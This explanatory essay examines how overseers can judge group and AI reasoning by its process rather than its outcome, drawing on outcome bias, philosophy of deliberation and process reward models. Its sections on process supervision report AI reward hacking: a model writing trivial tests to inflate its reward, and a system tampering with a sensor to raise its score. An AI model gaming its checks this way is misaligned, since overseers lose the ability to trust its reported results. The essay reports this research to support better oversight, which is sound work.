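# How an overseer can judge the quality of collective reasoning apart from its outcome

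## The overseer's task and a running example

The quality of collective reasoning is how well a group gathers, shares and weighs the reasons for a decision before making it. It differs from the quality of the result, because luck also affects how a decision turns out. Anyone who has to reward or correct a group can judge it by its reasoning or by its result, and the result is usually much easier to judge. Teachers face this choice when they grade group projects, and hospitals face it when they review how a team treated a patient. Developers of AI systems now face it too, when they set several AI agents to work on one task and train them on scores.

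An *overseer* is a person, group or AI system that evaluates a group's reasoning and whose evaluation has consequences for the group. For example, a senior doctor who reads the minutes of a case conference and asks the team to reconsider is an overseer. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, uses it for "whatever the source of the reward is".

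*Deliberation* is an exchange of reasons among several people or AI agents before the group decides, as when three engineers argue over which of two pumps to buy. The overseer sees a *transcript*, the record of that exchange.

*Outcome supervision* is feedback based only on the final answer or on what followed from it. The engineers' manager would be using it if they paid the engineers a bonus for a pump that still runs after a year. *Process supervision* is feedback based on the reasoning that led to the answer. For example, the manager could read the minutes on the day of the purchase and mark the engineers down because nobody asked about spare parts.

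### The case for supervising process

In Ought's 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained why the research organisation, which built an AI research assistant, wanted systems whose individual steps people could understand and check.

Their first reason is that the outcomes of many important tasks come too late to learn from. Someone who forecasts the effects of a vaccine over decades, or advises on a policy, cannot wait for the result before improving the method. People do trust some work of this kind before seeing its outcome. Engineers had no earlier launches of very similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

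The second reason is that a capable system can game an outcome measure, because the measure tracks whether things seem good, which is only a proxy for whether they are. If tampering with a sensor raises the score with less effort than doing the work, a system under enough pressure to score well will eventually tamper with the sensor. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare two ways to train an AI adviser for business decisions. One uses returns, so the adviser learns to pick what looks good in hindsight. The other has it imitate choices that a well-equipped human supervisor approves before the outcome is known.

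Farquhar and colleagues produced a small example of this gaming. They had a language model write test cases for a programming task and then write a program, which they scored on those same tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on better tests that it had never seen. They propose that the overseer instead rate each step by how useful it expects the step to be, and that the rating must not depend on what happened afterwards.

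They admit that this approach has a limitation, because an overseer that judges in foresight can approve only what it understands. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, top players thought one of its moves was a blunder and realized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer using process supervision would have marked that move down. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, raises a similar concern about science. An overseer that rewards experiments for statistically significant results brings back the pressure that produces false discoveries, but one that checks only whether researchers followed their registered plan may restrict them so much that they discover nothing.

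Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), where he says the label equivocates between "a plan and a hope". The plan is to have people check the steps that an AI system prints out. The hope is that the printed steps are the only process going on, and checking them does not make that true. A transcript of a group's discussion has the same limitation, because it records what the members said and may leave out what influenced them.

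In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was unclear which kind of supervision would prevail. Researchers have since compared the two directly, and in 2026 developers still train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is right.

### Outcome bias

Luck is a third reason to look at process, and it would apply even if outcomes arrived promptly and nobody gamed them. Decision analysts consider the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome elementary, but most people stop making it once they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) named this error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. A judge shows outcome bias by letting the outcome change the rating of a decision when the outcome has no bearing on how good the decision was.

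In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated a list of medical decisions. One concerned a man of 55 who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in the other. The students had to rate "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it", from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

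There were only twenty students, and each rated both versions. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would have narrowed the gap. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.36 points in the same direction as the students' gap of 0.90.

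Believing that outcomes should not count does not seem to do much to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias. Aiyer and colleagues also found the bias among the 44 of their participants who thought outcomes should not count, though that is a small group, and most of the others thought outcomes should count. An instruction to ignore the result is therefore weak protection, and it is safer to have the overseer score the transcript before the result is known.

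Outcomes can still be evidence of decision quality. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the decision maker knew things that the judge cannot see, a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. The outcome is irrelevant to the rating only when the judge has all the information the decision maker had. Whether an overseer has it depends on how much of what the group knew is in the transcript.

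### Four transcripts

Suppose that three agents must choose between options A and B. Ten equally weighted facts bear on the choice, six for A and four for B. All three agents know the four facts for B, and each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each agent therefore sees four facts for B and only two for A, although the group's combined facts favour A. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling the facts that each of them alone knows. Here are four ways the discussion might go.

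| Transcript | Discussion | Choice | Result | Verdict on outcome | Verdict on process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The agents pool all ten facts | A | A succeeds | Good | Good |
| T2 | They politely discuss only the four shared facts | B | B fails | Bad | Bad |
| T3 | They discuss only the four shared facts, then follow a hunch | A | A succeeds | Good | Bad |
| T4 | Identical to T1 up to the decision | A | An unforeseeable event ruins A | Bad | Good |

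An overseer judging process must give T1 and T4 the same score. The two transcripts are identical up to the decision, so any difference in score could come only from something the group could not have known. An easy way to test an overseer is to attach a good ending and a bad ending to the same transcript and see whether the score changes.

Penalising T4 is unfair, and it may also teach the group to stop doing what it did well. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this on single AI agents that write themselves notes after each run. Across 256 invented tasks, a log showed that one tool had worked in 80–93% of its runs and another in only 50–70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson alongside the log and picked the worse tool in 11.6% of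 cases, against 0.4% when the note was irrelevant. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, an agent had some reason to suspect a new fault. Because the worse tool worked in 50–70% of its runs, an overseer judging by single outcomes would have praised the wrong choice at least about half the time.

T3 is the opposite trap, because the group is right but nothing it said explains why. AI judges are prone to pass such cases. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave models solutions to mathematics problems that had a valid answer but a simple flaw in the reasoning, such as a missing step or a circular argument. Recent leading models graded between 17% and 48% of these solutions as flawless. The best model, Claude Fable 5, caught the flaw 83.4% of the time. People recruited online caught it 74.5% of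 the time, on a set that left out the harder problems. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the bad step.

Medicine also has T3 cases. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed real hospital admissions to AI systems one stage at a time, so that each decision rested only on the evidence available by then. Among the runs from a cardiology department that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that clinicians rated as a moderate or severe potential harm to the patient. Checking only the final diagnoses would have missed all of these decisions. The exact figure deserves some caution because clinicians agreed poorly with one another about what counts as potential harm.

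In the remaining case, T2, both verdicts are bad, but outcome supervision is still not enough because "B failed" does not tell the group what to change. The group needs to hear that its members never asked each other what else they knew. Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of responding to an AI system's first error. A bare instruction to reconsider resolved 24.8% of errors at the next stage, while a correction that named the problem and gave the reasons resolved 73.6%. However, new and unrelated unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of the fuller corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare instructions, so explaining the error did not make the rest of the case safe.

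An overseer with only the transcript may not notice this. T2 looks sound because the agents mention four facts, all in favor of B, discuss them courteously, and make a choice that follows from what they said. The transcript doesn't include the six facts that the agents knew but never mentioned. In Baron and Hershey's terms, only the decision makers knew these facts, so B's failure would be a legitimate hint that something went wrong. To give T2 the low mark it deserves on process alone, the overseer needs a separate record of what each agent knew at the start.

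### What a specification must settle

An overseer can follow the instruction to "judge the process" only if it specifies what to judge, which criteria to use, how to combine them, and who does the judging.

An overseer could judge the whole transcript, a single turn, an argument that runs over several turns, or one agent's contribution. Suppose two agents in a group report their private facts and the third keeps quiet. A score for the group doesn't show who withheld what, and scoring each turn misses the withholding because the third agent has no turn to score.

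Suppose an overseer gives a score of 0 or 1 on each of three criteria: whether the agents were courteous, whether their choice follows from their stated reasons, and whether each agent shared what only it knew. T1 and T4 score 1, 1, 1, and T2 scores 1, 1, 0. If T3's agents were also polite, T3 scores 1, 0, 0, since they chose A after discussing only reasons for B. Without the third criterion, T2 would score the same as T1.

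The rule for combining the marks matters just as much. Averaging gives T2 0.67 and T3 0.33, so good conduct partly makes up for missing information. Taking the lowest mark is stricter and gives both 0, but it hides that the T2 group at least followed its own stated reasons. Chen and colleagues rate a clinical decision by its worst parts. It gets the validity rating of its least acceptable element and the harm rating of its most dangerous one, and the two ratings stay separate.

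Whoever judges, human or AI, someone must also decide how much the judge may know. In *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how AI models reason about images that contain text, the judge never sees the final answer, so a right answer cannot earn credit for bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues took the other course and told their AI judge the patient's final diagnosis, because it exposes risks that the treating system missed. They added four rules against hindsight:

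- The judge rates each decision on the evidence available at the time.
- It accepts any defensible alternative.
- It does not penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it.
- It records moderate or severe harm only where there is a credible consequence for this patient, and a mere disagreement over the diagnosis is not one.

The judge still rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings. Hindsight alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the clinicians also knew the diagnosis.

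Hiding what happened after A or B was chosen removes nothing the overseer needs to judge the four transcripts, and it keeps T4 from being judged by its outcome. Hiding the choice as well would stop an overseer who favours A from approving T3 without scrutiny, but it would also remove the only line that shows T3's conclusion contradicting its discussion.

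## What could make a deliberation good apart from its result

An overseer who gives T1 and T4 the same high score for pooling facts needs a reason other than A's success. Philosophers who study group knowledge and democracy have proposed three. Pooling facts might be good because groups that do it tend to reach the truth, because it is part of a procedure that is both fair and better than chance, or because proper inquiry requires it regardless of the outcome.

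### A tendency to reach the truth

Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, judges social practices by their effect on people's beliefs. A practice is good if it increases its users' possession of truth "on average", and bad if it decreases it. Possession comes in degrees. If an agent's confidence in option A rises from 0.40 to 0.80 as the others report their facts, that is a gain if A is the better option and a loss if B is.

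Someone who holds the instrumental view can still praise T4, because the standard is an average over many uses of a type of procedure. Groups that pool their facts choose the better option more often than groups that don't, and one unforeseeable accident barely changes that average. T3 gets a low mark by the same standard, since no one would expect a group to succeed again by following a hunch that contradicts everything it has said.

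The difficulty is deciding which type a transcript belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes this point about individual judges. A person may usually be right about guilt in general but usually wrong when honest-looking witnesses are lying. T2 has the same problem. Discussing the facts that everybody knows is probably a decent habit across all decisions, but in a hidden profile those facts point the wrong way by design, so the same habit leads to the worse option every time. An overseer therefore needs to know which situation the group was in to say how reliable its procedure was.

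The instrumental view also rules out some popular criteria. Goldman sees no intellectual merit in consensus as such. People could agree that the earth is flat, and the T2 group agreed completely. He also does not accept equal chances to speak as a general standard. It seems unobjectionable that newspapers give their columnists more space than ordinary readers and that philosophy journals turn most people away. An overseer who follows him would reward equal turns only where they help the group find the truth.

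*Veritism and Epistemic Value* examines an objection from critics called the swamping problem. If truth is all that matters, it is hard to say what a reliable process adds once the group has the right answer. T1 and T3 both ended with A, so why prefer T1? One of Goldman's replies is that a true belief from a reliable process has greater future value. The T1 group will probably pool its facts next time too. That is a good enough answer for an overseer, whose scores are meant to affect what the group does next. His other reply is that people come to value reliable processes for their own sake because those processes usually lead to truth. That may explain why people prefer T1, but it gives less reason to think T1 is better.

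### Fairness and better than chance

Estlund (1997), in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, starts by asking why citizens who voted against a law, and still think it wrong, should obey it. An overseer faces a similar question when deciding whether to let a group's decision stand despite disagreeing with it.

Estlund argues that a good deliberation needs more than a fair procedure that gives everyone an equal say, because a coin flip does that too. "Nothing could be fairer", he writes, yet hardly anyone would feel bound by a law chosen that way. Adding discussion doesn't solve this. He imagines a group that debates properly and then draws at random from every option that still has at least one supporter. This is fairer than voting in one respect, because having few supporters doesn't put a view at a disadvantage. Anyone who would still rather vote must want something besides fairness, and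 Estlund thinks it is a better chance of getting the answer right.

His own standard, *epistemic proceduralism*, therefore requires the procedure to be fair. It must also do better than chance, and be the best available at finding right answers, on grounds that every reasonable citizen could accept. A decision made this way has authority even when it is wrong. The outvoted must comply but need not change their minds, whereas Rousseau expected them to conclude that they had been mistaken. An overseer using this standard would not fault a member for still objecting at the end of the transcript.

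Scored this way, T1 and T4 pass on both parts. T2 passes on fairness, because all three agents had their say, but fails badly on the other part, because its method would never have chosen A and a coin would have chosen it half the time. T3 might pass on fairness, but nothing in the transcript suggests that the hunch was better than a coin.

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, finds the coin-flip argument hasty because deliberation, unlike a coin flip, also shapes what people want and which options they consider. Her main complaint is that a theory built around a correct answer implies that lasting dissent is somebody's error, and so leaves out what the group can learn from it. She quotes a reply from Estlund's later work, that "more minds will tend to bring more relevant reasons into play". On this view, dissent matters as a means to better answers. That seems sufficient for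 the hidden profile, where an objector is useful because they may hold a missing fact, but it is less convincing where people disagree about their goals.

### Following the norms of inquiry

Those disagreements are where Peter begins. People have good reasons for holding different views of what a good outcome would be, so she argues that taking part in the evaluation is itself part of what makes a decision legitimate. On her *pure epistemic proceduralism*, a decision is legitimate if it results from a process that is fair both politically and in how it handles knowledge. It does not have to match any further correct answer. She takes her example of the second kind of fairness from the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who lists four norms:

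- There are recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- People take up criticism, and critics respond to the replies.
- Participants appeal to public standards, which they can also question.
- Social, political or economic power does not buy intellectual authority.

An overseer can look for all four in a transcript without knowing the answer. T1 and T4 again score the same, and T3 scores badly because its agents ignored their own discussion when they chose. T2 would pass a mechanical checklist, since its agents had a forum and equal standing, and they ignored no criticism because nobody made any. But it would fail Longino's broader demand that claims face criticism from a variety of perspectives. A later paper, *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation* (Peter, 2012), adds that participants must be willing to spell out the evidence for their beliefs. This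 does not quite cover T2, where the six missing facts counted against what the agents believed, so an overseer would still need the criterion that each agent shares what only it knew.

Estlund had already made the most serious objection to this kind of view in 1997. He argued that if a procedure is good because it gives more weight to better reasons, something other than the procedure must make those reasons better. The defender then relies on the outside standard that the theory was supposed to do without. In 2008 Peter answered that none of Longino's norms refers to a correct outcome, and that knowledge consists entirely in people engaging critically with each other in an open and non-authoritarian way.

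By 2012 she had given up a good deal of this. She still held the pure view of democratic legitimacy, but wrote that in matters of belief the value of deliberation is "never purely procedural", because only accuracy has intrinsic epistemic value. She still thought that members have a duty to each other. Suppose two equally capable members have shared their evidence, and one is 20% confident in A while the other is 80% confident. On her account, each has some reason to move towards the other, even if one of them is right. She adds that procedure matters more the less access anyone has to the truth.

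An overseer can therefore roughly match the standard to the kind of question. Whether a pump will last a year has an answer, so norms for discussing pumps should help people find it. If a hospital board is divided over what it owes to future patients, the overseer may have little to assess except how the members treated each other's arguments, and perhaps whether they reached meta-consensus, which is agreement about which considerations count.

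### The jury theorem and independence

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that, in one case, a condition on the process makes a group more reliable. The group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the votes are *independent*, meaning that whether one voter is right does not affect the chance that the others are. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters increases.

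Take five voters who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Now suppose their votes are perfectly correlated, so all five are right or all five are wrong. The majority is then right with probability 0.6, the same as a single voter.

The gap matters to Estlund's view. He considers an alternative to voting called "Queen for a Day", in which a randomly chosen member makes each decision. This is fair, and with these voters it is right 60% of the time, better than a coin flip. Voting is more accurate than this only if the voters judge independently. Estlund doubted that the theorem applies to real elections, and accepted that his theory would imply using Queen for a Day if it did better than voting.

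Independence is therefore a natural criterion for an overseer, who can partly check for it without knowing the answer, for example by seeing whether members wrote down their views before hearing anyone else's. A secret ballot is not enough to ensure it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, votes also become correlated when voters have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room. Three copies of one AI model working from the same files would share most of these causes.

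Discussion can make members' judgments less independent, because members who share their sources end up judging from the same material. It can also make each member more likely to be right. The table gives the majority's chance of being right for five voters at three levels of individual competence.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Independent votes | Perfectly correlated votes |
|---|---|---|
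| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.8 |

If discussion raises each voter's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 but removes all independence, the group's accuracy still improves, from 0.683 to 0.8. If discussion raises each voter's accuracy only to 0.65, the group would have done better to vote without talking. The first row shows that independence lowers the group's accuracy when voters do worse than chance. The hidden profile is an extreme case, in which an immediate secret ballot would go three to nil for B.

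Discussion can also discredit bad evidence, whereas counting votes can only outnumber the people who rely on it. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, use the example of *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror produces a cheap copy of the supposedly unusual murder weapon. *Voting, deliberation and truth* describes an idealised model inspired by the same film, in which deliberating beats voting under some conditions. The encyclopedia's overall judgement is that deliberation usually helps, although groups also pass on misleading evidence and follow bad leaders. An overseer could reasonably ask for separate judgements before open discussion, then check whether members who changed their minds were responding to a new fact or just to the number of people on the other side.

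Under realistic assumptions, large groups do not reach the near-certainty that Condorcet predicted. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a version of his theorem in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. If everyone relies on the same evidence, and it misleads them in one case out of five, even a very large group will be wrong in about a fifth of cases.

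Another premise is that the voters are better than chance, and the overseer can't check this from a transcript at all. Estlund notes that an outvoted citizen has no firmer grounds for believing the premise than for believing that the majority got it wrong. To find out, someone would have to check how often such voters have been right.

### The circularity worry

Checking how often people have been right means looking at outcomes. On the instrumental view, and on the reliability half of Estlund's view, past results are a large part of the reason for choosing one criterion over another. The overseer's judgement may therefore not be fully separate from outcomes.

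Estlund and Landemore report two forms of this worry. One, which they trace to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is that nobody could assess how well deliberation finds right answers without another way to know them, and anyone who had one would not need the deliberation. But knowing the answers to some old cases does not provide the answer to the next one. The same argument would imply that there is no use in checking how reliable a medical test is. Doctors can learn this from patients whose illness they later confirmed by other means, and then use the test on a patient whose illness is still unknown. An overseer can likewise adopt a criterion because it accompanied good results in several hundred earlier groups, and apply it to T4 without looking at what happened to A.

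The judgement is then separate from the outcome of the case at hand, though not from outcomes in general. That is enough for the four transcripts, provided the overseer fixes the criteria in advance. An overseer who decides only after seeing A fail that the group should have discussed that risk is judging partly by the outcome.

The political scientist Sean Ingham's version is harder to answer. Anyone offering evidence that a procedure gives good political decisions has to assume which decisions were good, and people disagree about that. The cases anyone can check, such as logic puzzles or hidden profiles that an experimenter wrote, mostly have undisputed answers. Even there, whether good process predicts good results is an empirical question. Estlund and Landemore concede that more needs to be said about how to extrapolate from such cases to the many political questions on which people still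 disagree. Peter's norms don't require this extrapolation, but an overseer who relies on them alone cannot claim that a group with a high score is more likely to be right.

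## Judging single steps of reasoning

Machine learning researchers have done much of their work on process supervision in mathematics, where most problems have an undisputed answer. This lets them check whether the reasoning they score highly tends to reach the right answer. They usually judge a single line of a solution written by one model.

### Building a process reward model

A *process reward model* is a model trained to score individual steps of reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built one at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and researchers still use their data. They first trained a language model to start a new line for each step. People then labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Finally, they trained a second model to predict the labels from the problem and the solution so far.

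An overseer can use such a model to choose among answers. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and kept the one with the highest score. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is correct, so three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 score 0.51. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.95 score 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 score 0.61. Scoring a solution by its lowest step probability avoids this, but the results were similar. Choosing by the product gave a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum did so for 77.6%.

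The other use is training. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had a model propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that scored highest, and repeated this until the model gave an answer. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. A model trained this way may also learn whatever the scorer overrates.

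### Three definitions of a good step

The labels depend on what counts as a good step. A natural definition is a step that is correct given what came before it. Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators similar instructions. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to check, and a positive step also had to bring the solution closer. Annotators stopped at the first negative step, so they did not have to decide how to label steps after an error.

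A stricter definition counts a step as correct only if neither it nor any earlier step contains an error. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then counted every step before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They argue that later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself.

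The third definition is that the step raises the chance of a right final answer. Researchers estimate that chance with *rollouts*. They stop the solution after the step, have a model finish it several times, and count the successes. If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. Nobody has to read the step, so these labels cost much less than human ones. They are also noisy, since a step whose real chance is 0.5 will get six or more successes out of eight about 14% of the time.

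The three definitions can disagree completely. Suppose a model writes "7 × 12 = 94", but usually rechecks the product and corrects it.

| Step | Correct given what came before? | No error so far? | Rollout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 12 = 94", which 6 of 8 continuations correct | No | No | 0.75 |
| A correct step just before a part the model finds hard | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| A correct step that uses an earlier wrong number, which no continuation corrects | Yes | No | 0.00 |

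The false line gets the best rollout score. Jia, Fang and colleagues write that the score reflects the expected success of what comes later, not the correctness of the step itself. The score also depends on which model finishes the solution. A stronger model would repair the false product more often, so the same line would score higher.

Rollouts therefore make process supervision depend on the outcome again, because counting the successes requires knowing the right answer. This is still better than judging by one result, since averaging over many continuations in effect applies Goldman's standard to a single line.

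A step can also leave the chance of success high without having raised it. Suppose a model starts with a chance of 0.5 and can take two routes. On the safe route, its chance is 0.75 after both the first and second steps. On the better route, its chance falls to 0.2 after the first step, because it finds the right second step only one time in five, but rises to 1 if it finds that step. If the training reward is the sum of the chances after each step, the safe route gets 1.5 and the better route 1.2, so training favours the wrong route. If the reward is the sum of the changes in the chance, the safe route gets 0.25 and the better route gets −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5.

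Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove in general that rewarding the change in the chance of success leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. They note that rewarding the chance itself is widespread in training language models. An overseer can't learn from either reward whether a line is true.

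### Two early comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 right-answer solutions per model and counted those with at least one wrong step, which gives the rate of T3 cases (right answer, wrong reasoning).

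In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the solver must work out how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers got the right number, 12, after writing that there are "2 days in a day".

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
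| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison. Outcome supervision produced almost as many right answers, but more of them rested on bad reasoning. The study's headline results were drops in final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7% and in reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The starting figures come from two different earlier models. The system that reached both of the lower figures used a reward model trained on final answers, though one trained on step labels did about equally well. The reasoning-error figures are also rough, because raters disagreed. The 3.4% would be zero if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

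A scorer trained only on final answers reduces reasoning errors by a surprising amount. Uesato and colleagues found that its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time, and the final-answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right number. But when a group chooses between two options, bad reasoning will often lead to the better one by luck.

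A year later, Lightman and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 and harder problems, and found that step labels worked clearly better. Their process reward model, trained on step labels, beat both a reward model trained on final answers and a majority vote among the sampled solutions, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the vote.

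Lightman and colleagues caution that the two reward models are not directly comparable. Annotators had mostly seen wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly, while the outcome-trained model learned from a random sample about ten times as large. They therefore ran a second comparison with small models, all trained on the same solutions, and used the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Step labels again gave better results, but the size of the advantage depended on the baseline. Labels based on the final answer give full credit to T3 cases. Whole-solution labels worked noticeably better when the large model instead passed a solution only if every step looked correct. Lightman and colleagues prefer this second kind of label as the baseline for outcome supervision and invite readers to disagree. There is a good case for disagreeing, since a verdict that depends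 on every step still judges the process, even though it doesn't show which step is wrong.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their annotators could see the correct final answer, so even these labels were not independent of the outcome. Showing annotators the answer is easier to defend in mathematics than in Baron and Hershey's medical cases, because a wrong answer in mathematics proves that the solution contains a mistake somewhere.

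### Whether step labels are needed at all

Both studies found that step labels help at least a little, but people have to write them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie ask whether outcomes could supply the same information. Someone who sees only the totals on many shopping receipts can work out the price of each item, provided the baskets overlap in enough different ways. Their main theorem shows that a learner can do something similar with solutions, at a cost in data that grows only moderately with the number of steps. It makes four assumptions:

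- The learner has a fixed set of past solutions, collected independently with a single policy, meaning a single way of choosing steps.
- The outcome is the sum of a reward for each step, which depends only on the current state and the step taken.
- The true reward rule is among those the learner considers.
- The past solutions contain, often enough, every combination of state and step that the new policy would use.

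The error in estimating the value of a new policy is then, up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(R/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of past solutions, R the number of candidate reward rules, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, the largest factor by which the new policy uses any combination of state and step more often than the old one did. If solutions become twice as long and nothing else changes, the learner needs eight times as many past solutions for the same guarantee.

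The coverage assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose past solutions chose at random between two options at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If the state is just the step number, each choice is only twice as common as before, so C is 2, while the whole sequence of ten choices is 1,024 times as common. The theorem's strength is that it needs only the smaller number. But as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie concede, the state in a language model is usually taken to be the entire text so far, and covering every state then means covering whole sequences. A deliberation has the same difficulty, because a remark's effect depends on everything people have already said.

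The theorem is also about finding a good policy, not locating a mistake. Errors in the estimates for two steps can cancel out and leave the total correct. Such estimates are fine for a learner but of little use to an overseer who has to tell a group what to change. The theorem also doesn't cover learners that collect their own data as they go. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines that setting and finds a fundamental gap between feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps.

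### What current training rewards

The outcome-based training that most developers use in 2026 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to a problem, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If two of five solutions are right, each right one gets (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Every word in a solution gets the same value, so training penalizes the sound opening of a failed solution as much as the line containing the mistake.

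If all five solutions are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. Step scores could help here, since some wrong solutions get further than others before they fail. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses step scores only when the outcomes give no signal.

Researchers who have tried step rewards in this kind of training report mixed results. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on invented logic and algebra problems, half of which had no answer. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by tags, and scored the steps with an AI judge, by matching intermediate values, and with a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful signal, and any reward that seemed plausible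 for algebra did not suit logic. They give no figures for these attempts. Rewarding outcomes alone also failed on the algebra problems, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. Adding one complete correct solution to each group of samples raised the best model's accuracy from 50% to 99.3%.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) had more success with an even smaller model on GSM8K in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. Their step reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution. The model trained with it got 63.73% of answers right, compared with 53.75% when only the final answer was rewarded. A mix of the two rewards, with one-tenth of the weight on steps, did worse than either, at 49.30%.

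Rewarding each step produced more right answers in this study, but it may have made the reasoning as a whole worse. Palandye and colleagues assessed whether each chain of reasoning was logically well formed on 45 questions. Before any training, 56% of the chains were, compared with 40% after training on answers alone and 22% after training on steps alone. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim that step rewards lead to more valid steps. The sample is small, but the 22% figure fits their observation that the step-trained model wrote long chains that repeated or contradicted themselves. The best result, 60%, came from giving steps nine-tenths of the weight and the answer one-tenth.

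### Learning step scores from outcomes

Other researchers keep the easily collected outcome labels and try to get reliable step scores from them. Jia, Fang and colleagues work from the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as sound as its weakest step. Their scorer estimates the probability that each opening stretch of a solution contains an error. It then combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution, and training compares that with whether the final answer was wrong.

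Jia, Fang and colleagues combine the probabilities in a weighted average, in which stretches more likely to contain an error count for more. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 get weights of about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53, which gives 0.52. Every stretch affects the result, so training has to adjust the scores for all of them. When they used the highest probability instead, the scorer learned to give meaningful scores only at the last step, because the last stretch is the whole solution and its score alone can determine the result.

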